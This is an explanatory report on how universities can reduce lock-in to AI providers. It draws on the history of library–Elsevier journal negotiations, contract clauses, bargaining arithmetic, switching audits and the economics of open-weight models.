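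A similar right to a closed model would be expensive to honour, because the provider would have to keep computing power ready for every old model. Universities are therefore more likely to get notice before a model is retired than permanent access to it, unless they use open-weight models.

### An audit of one department

A university can find out how dependent it is by asking each department to list its uses of AI, estimate the days and money needed to move each one, and note what would stop if access ended tomorrow. Access can end for reasons outside the contract. Dong and colleagues noted that the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

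Consider an invented public health department with 40 staff, all on one provider's seat licences.

| Use | Working days to move | If access ended tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday writing by 36 people | 18 | Work slows down |
| Saved conversations | 6 | Staff lose those they haven't exported |
| Four custom assistants | 12 | Students wait longer for answers |
| Search of internal files | 10 | Staff search by hand |
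| Agent that sorts clinic reports every night | 25 | Reports pile up from the first night |
| Study that classifies 20,000 survey answers | 15 | The study stops halfway |
| Materials for two courses | 8 | Next week's classes need a new plan |
| Total | 94 | |

The 18 days for everyday writing allow each person half a day to get used to a new assistant. The 15 days for the survey allow the team to classify all the answers again, because if the team changed models halfway through, it could mistake a difference between models for a difference between respondents.

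If a working day costs $400, the move costs $37,600. Keeping both providers for two months adds $960 at UC Davis' seat price of $144 a year, bringing the total to $38,560. The department's seats cost $5,760 a year. If a rival charged half as much, the department would save $2,880 a year and need more than 13 years to recover the cost of moving.

Over a three-year contract, the current provider could raise the department's annual bill by about $12,900, to more than three times the present price, before it became cheaper to switch to an equally good rival charging today's price. A provider might not know these figures or risk raising the price that much, but the calculation shows how much a limit on price increases could be worth.

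Ranking the work by the days it would take to move can give different priorities from ranking it by the last column. Everyday writing would take longer to move than the course materials, but a lecturer with a class on Monday needs a replacement sooner. The department should first arrange fallbacks for the clinic reports, the survey and the classes, even if it never intends to leave the provider.

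The institution can also make leaving cheaper. If it waits until the survey is finished, it saves 15 days. If the programmers keep the agent's instructions and a few hundred correctly sorted reports outside the provider's system, they might move the agent in 10 days instead of 25. The cost of leaving then falls by nearly a third, to about $26,600.

Staff will often estimate these numbers badly. The department can check the estimates by moving one custom assistant to another model and timing the work. If it takes five days instead of the estimated three, the other estimates are probably too low. A public health department should also test a rival provider's model on its own questions about infectious diseases, because AI providers filter some requests about biological and chemical risks, and Dong and colleagues warned that these filters can block legitimate research.

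A model's retirement is a good time to repeat the audit, because the agent has to be retested even if the institution stays with the same provider. Suppose the programmers need 8 days to test it on that provider's next model and 25 days to move it to a rival. Switching would then add only 17 days of work. Closed models have lasted a median of 16 months, so a three-year contract would probably include about two retirements.

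### Turning the audit into contract terms

Education ministers asked for some of the same protections in a statement on AI in education, adopted at a UNESCO meeting in Paris in September 2026. *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》* (Mu, 2026), a report in a Chinese education newspaper, puts the number of countries at 23, while Panamá América's *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (2026) puts it at 25, including Brazil, Egypt and the United Kingdom.

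According to Mu, the ministers called for AI systems that outsiders can audit and data that users can move elsewhere. They wanted governments to estimate the full cost of a system before adopting it, including internet connections, equipment, local adaptation, exchange-rate risk, teacher training and the cost of leaving. They also promised to build their own ability to evaluate, monitor and, if necessary, switch off AI systems. Downes (2026) reported in *Global consultation on education in the age of AI* that UNESCO was still asking for comments, until 15 October, on background papers about AI procurement and total cost of ownership.

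A university can cite the statement in negotiations, but the statement does not oblige any company to accept a particular clause. How much the university gets will depend on its bargaining strength. The audit helps the university decide which of the following terms to insist on.

Notice of retirement protects studies, courses and agents from a sudden change of model. The major providers publish retirement dates on their websites, but those dates don't bind the provider unless the contract includes them. Twelve months' notice would be hard to get, because a developer would have to announce the retirement of a model with a 16-month life within four months of releasing it. Six months would cover a teaching term and give the invented department time to move its agent. The university should also ask for the old and new models to run alongside each other for part of that period, so that staff can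 compare them.

Export rights let a university take its work with it when the contract ends. The clause should name what staff can export, including conversations, the instructions and files behind custom assistants, and agents' activity records, and require formats that other software can open. The university should test the export before it signs, because a promise of "all data" is of little use if conversations arrive without dates or users' names.

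A cap on renewal prices limits how much the provider can raise prices once the university depends on it. Existing limits include Elsevier's 7.5% cap from 2002 and the fixed prices in Cal State's and UC's agreements with OpenAI. For AI, the cap should apply to credits as well as seats.

Universities can find out whether they are paying much more than others if they are free to disclose their prices. Public-records laws may not cover a private university, so it needs to remove any secrecy clause like those in Big Deal journal contracts before it signs. The US government's agreement with OpenAI goes further by including "most-favored pricing protections".

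Limits on data use would keep an AI provider from building a second business like Elsevier's on the university's work. The contract can forbid the provider to train models on prompts and files without permission, or to use records of what staff do for anything except running the service. It should also cover data the provider derives from those records, such as a profile of each department's research interests. Otherwise, the provider could delete the records and keep the profiles.

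A German journal contract shows what a weaker clause can achieve. In 2023, DEAL, a consortium of German research institutions, signed a transformative agreement with Elsevier that covers both reading its journals and publishing open access in them. The contract also provided for workshops about privacy on ScienceDirect, Elsevier's platform. Voegler (2026), who works for Elsevier, reported in *User data, trust, and scientific publishing* that the company had removed Google Analytics cookies, changed its default settings and promised a button to reject non-essential cookies. Elsevier also confirmed that it does not share ScienceDirect's personal data with other RELX businesses. Voegler acknowledged that some questions remained open. The clause required only workshops, but they led to specific changes, although these came almost three years into the relationship.

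Exit assistance helps prevent a gap between two services. Colorado's agreement with OpenAI comes up for renewal every year, so the university has a regular chance to leave, but it would still have to move its files. A fuller clause would require the provider to keep accounts open for a few months at the old price, have technical staff answer questions about exports, and confirm in writing that it has deleted the university's data. A university can use the audit to set the length of the exit period. The invented department's move would take 94 days of work. If two people could each spend half their time on it, they would need about 19 weeks, so a 30-day exit period would be far too short.

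## Negotiating together and being able to leave

Whether a provider will agree to such terms depends largely on what each side would lose without a contract. Libraries have tested this many times by cancelling journal packages, sometimes for years.

### How a fallback changes the price

An outside option is what a buyer can fall back on if it doesn't sign a contract. Suppose a library values a publisher's full package at $1 million a year. Without the package, the library would buy some single titles, borrow other articles and look for free copies. These would be worth $400,000 to it after expenses, so it should pay at most $600,000 for the package. Without a package deal, the publisher would still earn $180,000 from the single titles. Supplying the package costs it $20,000, so it should accept no less than $200,000.

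Any price between $200,000 and $600,000 leaves both sides better off than no deal. If they are equally good at bargaining and split the gain, they settle at $400,000.

The library can lower that price by improving its fallback. If faster borrowing raises the fallback's value to $600,000, the most the library should pay falls to $400,000 and the midpoint falls to $300,000. The library saves $100,000 a year even if it never uses the fallback.

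It can also make a failed negotiation more expensive for the publisher. If researchers would then stop reviewing for the journals, and this would cost the publisher $100,000, the publisher should accept as little as $100,000. The midpoint is then $350,000.

Ten such libraries can get a better price by negotiating together if losing all ten at once costs the publisher more than ten times as much as losing one. If every figure is just ten times as large, the midpoint is $4 million, which is still $400,000 each. A journal loses little if one university's authors go elsewhere, but it may lose citations and prestige if a whole country's authors do. If that would cost the publisher another $1.5 million, its minimum falls to $500,000 and the midpoint to $3.25 million, or $325,000 per library.

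A library that cancels alone can borrow from its neighbours, but it loses that option if they cancel too. In this example, if joint cancellation made each library's fallback worth $150,000 less, the consortium's advantage would disappear.

### The main cancellation fights

Germany's DEAL consortium began negotiating with Elsevier in 2016. It wanted a national contract that would let its members read Elsevier's journals and make their own articles open access immediately, at a price based on the number of articles they published. Some institutions let their contracts lapse at the end of that year. Elsevier cut off their access in January 2017 but restored it within weeks while talks continued. By 2018, about 200 institutions had no contract. The talks broke down that July, and Elsevier cut off access again.

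DEAL meanwhile signed with Elsevier's rivals. *Project DEAL* (Mills, 2020) describes DEAL's three-year contract with Wiley, which began in January 2019. German institutions got access to Wiley's journals back to 1997 and paid about $3,050 (€2,750) for each article their authors published. The parties expected 9,500 articles a year, at a total cost of about $29 million. Gerard Meijer, one of DEAL's negotiators, called the contract a "blueprint" for later ones, and Springer Nature agreed to similar terms that summer. Each contract strengthened DEAL's position against Elsevier by giving German authors more journals where their institutions would cover the cost of publishing.

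Elsevier signed in September 2023. It charged €2,550 per article in most of its subscription journals, slightly less than Wiley had charged over four years earlier.

| Buyer | What it wanted | Time without full access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEAL, Germany | National access and open publishing, priced per article | July 2018 to September 2023 | Contract to 2028 covering both |
| Bibsam, Sweden | Immediate open access for Swedish articles, at a sustainable price | July 2018 to the end of 2019 | Three-year contract covering reading and publishing |
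| University of California | Lower costs and open access for its articles in one contract | July 2019 to March 2021 | Four-year contract with discounted publishing fees |
| MIT | Authors' right to share their work freely | From mid-2020 | No new package; the library buys or borrows what it needs |

UC's libraries had been paying Elsevier about $11 million a year. Under the 2021 contract, the libraries paid the first $1,000 of each publishing fee, and Elsevier took 15% off the fee in most of its journals. UC authors write nearly a tenth of American research articles, so Elsevier had more to lose than the subscription. UC also had its professors' support, which many other universities were not sure they could get, according to *The Role of the Academic Library*. In 2019, about 30 UC researchers stopped editing for Elsevier's Cell Press journals until UC and Elsevier reached an agreement.

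MIT acted alone and relied on other ways of getting articles. Its library estimated that it saved about $2 million a year, more than 80% of what it had spent with Elsevier, and could fill most requests for articles within minutes. MIT is a wealthy university with a long-standing policy of putting its own papers online, so a poorer library might not manage as well.

Germany, Sweden and UC all eventually signed transformative agreements, so they got better terms but remained Elsevier's customers. Mills also relayed a concern from an association of open-access publishers that many small publishers cannot negotiate such national deals. A consortium can therefore win a better contract from a large company while putting that company's small competitors at a disadvantage.

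### What researchers did without access

*No deal* (Fraser, Hobert and colleagues, 2023) examined about 400,000 articles that researchers at DEAL institutions published between 2012 and 2020. Elsevier's share of these articles fell, and it fell fastest between 2018 and 2020, after Elsevier cut off access. The share of citations that went to Elsevier articles also fell, but by less. Apparently, German researchers became less willing to publish with Elsevier but could still find most of the articles they wanted to cite.

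The dispute may not explain the whole drop in publishing. DEAL's contracts with Wiley and Springer Nature began to pay German authors' fees in the same period, so some authors may have left Elsevier because publishing elsewhere had become easier. Citations are also an incomplete measure of harm, because they don't reflect the extra time a researcher spends finding an article or the cases where a doctor gives up looking for one.

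Losing access was easier to bear partly because libraries often kept the older issues they had paid for. They missed little at first and more as journals published new articles, whereas a publisher loses revenue from the start.

Interlibrary loan, in which one library sends another a copy from its own collection, replaced some of the lost access. In Times Higher Education's *Three major research universities opt out of new Elsevier deal* (2026), a senior librarian at a British university that turned down Elsevier's 2026 contract said that researchers at universities without an Elsevier contract usually got articles within half an hour. This works well as long as enough other libraries still subscribe.

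Many authors also post preprints (versions of their articles from before peer review) or put accepted manuscripts in a university repository. By 2018, nearly half of newly published articles were free to read in some form, according to estimates cited in *Sci-Hub provides access to nearly all scholarly literature* (Himmelstein, Rodriguez Romero and colleagues, 2018).

Sci-Hub is a website that distributes articles without regard to copyright. Alexandra Elbakyan, a graduate student from Kazakhstan, started it in 2011. It gets past paywalls partly by using leaked university passwords. Himmelstein and colleagues compared Sci-Hub's March 2017 list of its articles with a register of 81.6 million scholarly texts. Sci-Hub had 85.1% of the articles in subscription journals and 96.9% of Elsevier's. It covered more of the subscription articles than the University of Pennsylvania, a large research university,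 did.

American courts ordered Sci-Hub to pay $15 million to Elsevier and $4.8 million to the American Chemical Society. Several of its web addresses stopped working, but the site moved to others. Using it may break the law in many countries, so a library cannot include it in a cancellation plan. It still weakens a publisher's threat to cut off access, because both sides know that some researchers will use it.

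Sci-Hub's effect is easy to exaggerate. By one estimate, based on the site's records from 2015 and 2016, users in the United States downloaded 48 papers from Elsevier's website for every one from Sci-Hub. Sci-Hub also had a smaller share of new articles than of older ones, and it largely stopped adding new ones at the end of 2020 because of a court case in India.

Universities that buy AI have a similar legal fallback in open-weight models, so a closed provider's threat to cut them off can do less harm than a publisher's could in 1995.

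### British universities and the Elsevier deal

Jisc, a non-profit technology organisation for British education, negotiates with the five largest publishers on behalf of the country's universities. The universities were spending £112 million a year with these publishers and wanted cuts of 5 to 15%, or £5.6 million to £16.8 million, in the contracts that began in 2026. After nine months of talks, Jisc said it had achieved savings compared with past prices. Each university could then decide whether to accept each publisher's offer.

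Sheffield, Surrey and York had already left the previous Elsevier contract at the start of 2025. According to Times Higher Education's *Early Elsevier exits set tone for UK publishing costs showdown* (2025), they signed cheaper contracts for smaller sets of the most-used journals. All three also turned down Elsevier's new national deal, and by February 2026 Kent, Essex, Sussex, Lancaster and Swansea had done the same. Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh accepted it. Swansea also rejected Springer Nature's offer.

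Most of the universities that gave reasons mentioned money. Sheffield called the deal "financially unsustainable" in Times Higher Education's *Another three UK universities decline new Elsevier deal* (2026), although it signed with the other four publishers. Essex objected to higher prices and to Elsevier's position on open access. Kent planned to use some of its savings to pay publishing fees, including fees for Elsevier journals, so Elsevier would get part of the money back.

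Sussex said its decision to cut Elsevier subscriptions was "not a cancellation". Fasli (2026) explained in *Changes to our Elsevier journal subscriptions* that the university would keep a set of frequently used journals, chosen using usage data and a consultation with academics. Sussex chose Elsevier for the cuts because the publisher's journals cover every subject, so the losses would not all fall on one faculty.

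The eight universities are about 5% of Britain's roughly 150. Elsevier said the "vast majority" had accepted, but David Prosser of Research Libraries UK, a group of large libraries, expected more to leave. He said in Times Higher Education's *‘Silent decoupling’ under way as Elsevier talks near crunch point* (2026) that the number could be well into double figures within a year or so, because some universities were leaving without announcing it.

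Jisc may have negotiated well even though these universities left. The librarian who described interlibrary loans thought Jisc had got a good deal but the university could not afford it. In the bargaining example, a price of $400,000 is good for a library that would pay up to $600,000 but too high for one that would pay only $300,000. Universities that mainly teach have a particular reason to refuse, because they publish little and the contract covers publishing as well as reading. Some felt they were subsidising research universities.

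The early departures strengthened the other universities' position by showing that a British university could manage with a smaller package. But a consortium loses some bargaining power when members leave one at a time. Elsevier kept most of its British revenue and could negotiate with each leaver separately, whereas in Germany it faced about 200 institutions with the same demands. British universities also disagreed about how the talks had ended. Essex said the sector had accepted Elsevier's final offer in principle, while Sussex said the offer had not met the sector's requirements.

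Some universities are therefore leaving the British consortium, and their reasons show that members have better alternatives than before. Jisc could try to keep members together by negotiating a small package alongside the full one. Elsevier already sells small packages to universities that leave.

### Buying AI together

Jisc also negotiates for software. In *Working together on digital solutions is the sector's strongest move*, Jisc reports that its members saved more than £500 million in 2024/25 through over 300 licence agreements with publishers and companies such as Adobe and Microsoft. The saving depends on what universities would otherwise have paid, so the real figure is smaller if Jisc compared its prices with list prices that few large buyers pay.

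Each year, Jisc places a single order for Adobe's programs on behalf of about 300 institutions, according to its *Reshaping buying in education with joint procurement*. Adobe gets one large order instead of hundreds of small ones, so it may be able to offer a lower price without earning less.

In a statement published on 27 October 2026, several British education organisations urged AI companies to be more open about costs and governance. They also wanted to be able to adapt to new technology without needless disruption or extra fees, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities push for AI firms to be more transparent on costs* (2026). Wonkhe's *Jisc explains procuring AI the sensible way* (2026) described the underlying advice as treating AI like any other purchase.

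A similar appeal to software companies has had limited success. In *Navigating financial challenges* (2024), Jisc asked suppliers to offer cost-effective products because universities were short of money. Eighteen months later, in *A sector call to software suppliers for collaboration*, Jisc called progress "uneven" and repeated its requests. In the bargaining model, a request changes the price only if the supplier would lose something by refusing it.

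Separate contracts make that loss smaller. *Jisc and UKUPC collaboration on software procurement*, from the British purchasing consortium NWUPC, warns that universities' joint dealings with suppliers grow weaker as more institutions sign their own deals. It also reports unsustainable price increases, especially for online software that universities buy on their own. A university that signs its own AI contract may get the tool sooner, but it leaves the others with a smaller joint order to offer suppliers.

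Even a national consortium would have less bargaining power with an AI provider than with a publisher. The £112 million that British universities spent with the five publishers would have been about 4% of the revenue of Elsevier's division if it had all gone to Elsevier. The same sum would be about 0.2% of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. Universities can also withhold articles from a publisher, but they can offer an AI provider only their endorsement and the chance to reach students who may become paying customers, which are probably worth less to it than articles are to a publisher.

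Universities have much better alternatives in AI than in academic publishing, so a consortium may help its members most by improving their fallback options. It could test rival models on typical university tasks once for all members, sign a contract with a second provider that any member can use, and tell members what others pay. A small college could not afford to do all this alone.

A consortium also needs to stay independent enough to recommend leaving a provider. On 19 October, eight days before the statement on AI costs, Jisc and Google announced a two-year partnership to help British universities and colleges adopt AI, according to Research Information's *Jisc and Google launch two-year partnership to accelerate AI adoption*. The partnership may give Jisc useful knowledge and direct contact with Google, but it may also make Jisc more reluctant to advise members to switch to a rival.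 The announcement is not evidence that this has happened.

### The dispute at the University of California

UC could hold out against Elsevier because the people who lost access supported the decision. If professors had demanded their journals back after a month, Elsevier would only have had to wait for UC to give in.

UC's agreement with OpenAI led to a dispute between the administration and the Academic Senate, through which professors help run the university. Susannah Scott, who chairs the Senate's Academic Council, wrote to UC's president on 30 October 2026 that the council did not oppose AI or the plan to give researchers access to it. After UC announced the deal on 19 November, she wrote again, complaining that the administration had not properly consulted the Senate and had told it of the final decision only an hour before the announcement. The Daily Bruin quoted her as saying that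 professors disagreed about the deal's merits but were "united in our concern about the decision-making process".

LAist's *UC gives students free access to ChatGPT* (2026) reported that faculty called the deal "unwise". The University of California Faculty Association, a separate organisation, had argued a month earlier that AI "should be a matter of Senate authority". In *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026), the association complained that UC's introduction of AI had been chaotic and had added to professors' work.

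UC replied that it had consulted the faculty, according to the Korean news report *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발* (송, 2026). The administration also argued that many people at UC already used AI and that the agreement would give students equal access whether or not they could afford a subscription. Professors can still keep AI out of their courses.

UC needed its professors' support more when it cancelled its Elsevier subscriptions than when it signed with OpenAI, because cancelling took away something they used. Professors can ignore ChatGPT, so UC could sign without their agreement. The dispute may matter more when the one-year contract ends. By then, some professors will have built courses or research around ChatGPT, and others will still resent how UC introduced it. If OpenAI asks for a much higher price, UC will need both groups to accept a replacement.

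UC has alternatives to build on. UCLA, one of its campuses, already offers students Google's Gemini, and staff in UC's central office can learn to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through a training programme. People who already know a second assistant will find it easier to stop using the first.

### What is known about leaving an AI provider

Campus-wide AI contracts are so new that there is little public evidence of universities replacing one large AI provider with another. The US government's break with Anthropic is a much larger case. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. He told most agencies to stop immediately but gave the Defense Department and some others six months.

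The two deadlines fit what an audit of a university department would suggest. Staff can stop using a chat assistant in a day, but a model that runs inside other systems takes months to replace. However, the government set the six-month deadline, and a federal judge suspended the order in March, so the case doesn't show how long a full replacement takes or what it costs. It does show that a buyer may have to leave a provider for political reasons, even if it is satisfied with the price and the product.

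British universities offer a closer example with Turnitin, whose software checks students' work for copied text and signs of AI writing. Southampton, Newcastle and Westminster decided in 2026 not to renew their contracts. Turnitin had planned new terms from 7 July that would let it use AI tools to process students' work in new ways. Universities complained, some of them through UCISA, an association for university technology staff, and Turnitin postponed the change.

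The company said it trained a model only to recognise text probably written by AI, not to generate text. Dickinson (2026), in *A supplier shouldn’t be able to rewrite who owns students’ essays*, argued that neither removing students' names nor a university's own regulations would settle who held the copyright.

Of the three universities, Southampton and Newcastle left because they were worried about the use of data for AI, while Westminster gave other reasons. According to *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (Luckhurst, 2026), Westminster said that students found it confusing to submit work through several systems, and that checking for copied text did little to stop them from using AI to write essays. It also considered AI detectors inconclusive and worried about false accusations. Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, admitted in Times Higher Education's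 *Turnitin chief* (2026) that the company had explained the new terms badly, but thought some universities were using them as an excuse to save money.

His explanation and the universities' may both be right. In the bargaining model, a university leaves once the price exceeds what the product offers over its fallback. Generative AI reduced the value of checking for copied text, the new terms added a risk, and tighter budgets made the same fee harder to justify. Universities can therefore drop a product quite quickly, even one that nearly all of them used.

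Leaving still takes time. Newcastle will keep Turnitin until the end of the 2026–27 academic year and Westminster until July 2027, so both have most of a year to prepare. Jisc's *Digital Assessment and feedback framework*, a notice to suppliers, sets out plans for a joint purchasing framework for assessment software, which may soon make it easier for other universities to find a replacement.

### Rehearsing a departure

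A university can find out how good its fallback is by using it for a while. The invented public health department described earlier has 40 staff, pays $5,760 a year for its seats, and would need 94 working days to move to a rival. It collects 200 real tasks from the past month, including difficult ones, and runs them on its current model and the rival's. Staff then mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

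Suppose they accept 184 of the current model's answers and 176 of the rival's. If the department gives its model 12,000 such tasks a year, the rival would produce about 480 more unacceptable answers. Correcting them would take 80 hours at ten minutes each, and would cost $4,000 at $50 an hour.

That estimate is rough. Suppose the current model alone succeeded on 16 tasks, the rival alone succeeded on 8, and the two had the same result on the rest. The true difference could then plausibly be between zero and about nine percentage points, which would put the yearly cost between zero and about $9,000. The department can narrow this range by testing more tasks. It should also examine serious mistakes separately, because missing one disease outbreak matters more than writing dozens of clumsy emails.

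The department can now set its walk-away price, the most it should pay its current provider before leaving is cheaper. The table assumes that the rival charges the same for its seats and that the cost of moving is spread over a three-year contract. In the second column, the department has waited until its survey is finished and kept its agent's instructions and test cases outside the provider's system.

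| Yearly cost of using the rival | Unprepared | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | $5,760 | $5,760 |
| Moving, spread over three years | $12,853 | $8,853 |
| Correcting extra mistakes | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Walk-away price | $22,613 | $18,613 |

Preparation lowers the walk-away price by $4,000 a year. The department can benefit even if it stays, because the provider has less room to raise the price.

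The rehearsal should also include a day or two without the current provider. This could expose problems that tests on saved tasks would miss, such as only one programmer knowing how to restart the agent that sorts clinic reports. Staff who have done a day's work on the rival's model are also more likely to support leaving than those who first hear of the decision when their access ends.

Before negotiations begin, the department should agree on its walk-away price with the people who would have to do the extra work. It can tell the provider that it has tested a rival, but it should not reveal that price, because the provider could then ask for just under $18,613.

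A department also needs to start early. The move would take about 19 weeks, and choosing and approving a new supplier may take several more months. A department that starts a month before its contract expires cannot leave on time, whatever its walk-away price. It should therefore ask for a short extension at the current price before it discusses a longer contract.

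## Deciding whether to build or fund an alternative

A university can fall back on an alternative only if somebody has already built it and keeps paying for it. Researchers and libraries have spent about thirty years building open access as an alternative to subscription journals. Millions of articles are now free to read, but Elsevier's profit margin is about the same as in 2013. Universities that want to run their own AI or help pay for a public model can learn from how the large publishers kept their margins as open access grew.

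### The routes to open access

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, proposed the cheapest route in 1994. Researchers would keep publishing in ordinary journals but also post their accepted manuscripts in a free online archive, or repository. Posting takes the author a few minutes, but publishers often impose an embargo, a period when the free copy must stay hidden.

Ciriminna, Li Petri and colleagues (2025), in *Open and impactful academic publishing*, interviewed Harnad thirty years later. He thought progress had been too slow because authors wrongly believed they needed publishers' permission and universities hesitated to require deposits. In the Scopus database, the share of articles free through self-archiving fell from 9% in 2020 to 5% in 2023. In 2023, journals themselves made 38% of articles free, while 52% were available only by subscription, up from 49% in 2019.

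Authors kept posting their work. In Dimensions, a larger database, the number of self-archived articles doubled from about 400,000 in 2013 to 800,000 in 2022. Over the same period, the number of articles that journals made free grew fivefold, to 2 million.

Many of those journals charge authors a publishing fee, or APC. Others follow the diamond model, in which neither readers nor authors pay and universities, scholarly societies or governments cover the costs. Diamond journals outnumber fee-charging open-access journals, but most are small, and large networks such as Latin America's SciELO need steady public funding. Every library has access to a diamond journal whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to let others pay.

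### How the large publishers kept the money

Large publishers began offering open access inside their subscription journals. In these hybrid journals, an author can pay an article processing charge (APC) to make one article free to read while the rest stay behind the paywall. Suppose a journal publishes 1,000 articles a year and earns $2 million from subscriptions. If 100 authors each pay $3,000 and subscription prices stay the same, the publisher earns $2.3 million for the same 1,000 articles, which librarians call "double dipping".

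*The oligopoly's shift to open access* (Butler, Matthias and colleagues, 2023) estimates that authors and their institutions paid the five largest commercial publishers $1.06 billion in article processing charges between 2015 and 2018, about $612 million for fully open-access journals and $448 million for hybrid ones. *Estimating global article processing charges paid to six publishers* (Haustein, Schares and colleagues, 2024) puts spending at $8.3 billion for 2019 to 2023. Adjusted for inflation, yearly spending nearly tripled over that period, from $910 million to $2.5 billion.

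The two estimates cover different publishers. The later one includes MDPI, an open-access company founded in the 1990s that earned more from APCs in 2023 than Elsevier or Springer Nature, so some of the money went to newer firms. Both studies multiplied article counts by list prices, which overstates spending where publishers give discounts or waive fees for authors in poorer countries.

Transformative agreements were meant to end double dipping by combining reading and publishing in one contract. Under them, authors also stopped receiving a bill. *Choices of immediate open access and the relationship to journal ranking* (Wenaas, 2022) cites a survey of 2,112 people at North American universities in which more than half would not pay anything to publish. They were more willing if a library or grant covered the fee. When a university pays centrally, its researchers can choose an expensive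 journal without seeing the price, as they could with subscriptions.

Norway adopted such agreements in 2019. Wenaas examined 186,621 articles by researchers at Norwegian institutions and found that the hybrid share rose from 8.9% in 2018 to 27.2% in 2021, while repository deposits fell. Funders were also pressing authors to publish openly in those years, so the agreements may not explain the whole increase. The choice of journals suggests that authors liked the agreements because they could make their work free without giving up a prestigious journal. Norway ranks journals on two levels, and authors chose hybrid publishing twice as often in top-level journals as in ordinary ones. They chose fully open-access journals three times as often on the ordinary level, partly because many disciplines had no top-level ones.

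Funders have since become less willing than library consortia to support transformative agreements. The funders behind Plan S, a policy requiring immediate open access, supported the agreements only until the end of 2024. Journals were supposed to have converted to full open access by then, but few had. Jisc calculated in *A review of transitional agreements in the UK* (2024) that, at the 2018–2022 rate, the five largest publishers would need at least 70 years to convert the journals in their British agreements. The Gates Foundation stopped paying article processing charges in 2025. Consortia still sign transformative agreements because their members need to read the journals. Germany's agreement with Elsevier runs to 2028, and most British universities accepted Elsevier's 2026 offer, although at least eight refused.

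The history of academic publishing suggests that an open alternative widens access but established companies may collect much of the revenue. Publishers could do this because they still owned the journals authors wanted to publish in. Do AI providers have a similar advantage over open-weight models?

### Who earns money from open-weight models

Unlike a journal publisher, the developer of an open-weight model lets other companies sell access to it, within the limits of its licence. Closed providers therefore don't automatically profit when customers move to open models. On the OpenRouter marketplace, closed providers lost a large part of their share in the first half of 2026.

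A university that replaces a closed model with an open one may still pay another established firm, because open models also run on the cloud companies' computers and Nvidia's chips. However, it can change hosts without changing models, an option no journal publisher ever offered libraries.

Changing hosts requires some care. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) sent the same tasks to competing hosts of six open-weight models. The table shows their results for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

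| Task | Hosts | Correct answers, worst to best host | Dearest price compared with cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying text | 9 | 100% at every host | 4.8 times |
| Extracting information | 10 | 93 to 100% | 5.0 times |
| Multi-step mathematics | 11 | 40 to 75% | 6.1 times |

Hosts can get different results from the same parameters. To save memory, some store them less precisely, a technique called quantisation. Hosts also differ in how they schedule requests and how long they wait before giving up on one. Even two hosts that advertised the same precision could differ sharply in accuracy.

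These first tests were small, but He and colleagues also ran larger ones with 100 or 150 questions each. One host of Llama 3.3 did almost as well as the others on general knowledge but very badly on multi-step reasoning. A university that tested that host only on factual questions would have missed the problem.

More expensive hosts were reliably faster, but not reliably more accurate. In the small tests, the cheapest host was more than five percentage points less accurate than the best one in 28% of combinations of model and task, and the most expensive host fell that far short in 17%. When He and colleagues chose the cheapest host that passed both their accuracy test and an availability check, they typically paid half the most expensive host's price.

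The right choice of host also changes over time. Thirteen days after the first round, He and colleagues would have picked a different host in 4 of 17 comparable cases, mostly because hosts had become unavailable, recovered or left the market; prices hardly changed. Competition therefore benefits customers who keep testing hosts, and a consortium could run the tests once a month for all its members.

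### Who pays for the next open model

A company that hosts an open-weight model may owe the developer nothing, so customers can spend heavily on using the model without funding its successor. Open-access journals funded by article processing charges don't have this problem, because they collect a fee for each article they publish. Open-weight models are closer to diamond open-access journals, which charge neither authors nor readers and need funding from someone else.

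*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects training figures from developers' reports. The final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model took 2.8 million hours of chip time, which the company valued at $5.6 million. Epoch AI estimated that developing a model, including experiments, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run. On that basis, V3 needed $6.7 million to $22 million of computing, excluding salaries.

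Companies such as Amazon, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can pay such bills because they have investors or other lines of business. They can also keep their next model closed. Customers could keep using the old one, but it would fall further behind each month.

Non-profit developers have less money. In *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (Marketplace, 2025), Stella Biderman, who leads the research group EleutherAI, said she wanted research that did not depend on powerful technology companies. Her group built models from scratch to study questions such as how to stop a model from giving instructions for biological weapons. It relied on grants and donated cloud services, both of which donors can withdraw.

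A consortium that helps pay for a model can avoid one weakness of transformative agreements, under which institutions kept paying publishers year after year although few journals converted to open access. The consortium can release the money in stages, as the developer publishes the parameters, a licence that lets any company host them, and enough documentation for others to continue the work. If the developer later stops publishing its models, the consortium's members can keep using what it has already released.

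### How far open models lag behind

Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

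A three-month lag is shorter than many repository embargoes, which commonly last six months or a year. But when an embargo ends, readers get the article they were waiting for, whereas an open model with similar test scores is still a different model and may be worse at a particular job. A university would probably notice little difference when summarising reports or answering students' questions, but a laboratory that needs the most capable model available might notice a large one.

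The models a campus can run itself may lag further behind than these estimates suggest. Kimi K2, an earlier Moonshot model, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, more than the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight 80-gigabyte chips. A model with 27 billion parameters needs about 27 gigabytes and fits on one of those chips. Lu and colleagues, some of whom worked on Singapore's SEA-LION models, reported that the developers cut the latest version from 70 billion to 27 billion parameters because smaller models were cheaper to run.

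### Campuses that run their own AI

California has one of the largest shared systems, CENIC AIR. CENIC, which operates a computer network for the state's schools and universities, runs the system with the San Diego Supercomputer Center. In March 2026 it had 1,044 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI models) at more than 20 campuses, according to *How SDSC and CENIC Are Bringing AI Infrastructure to California's Classrooms* (Bruch, 2026). Each college buys and owns its equipment, while CENIC and the supercomputer centre handle operations, security and support.

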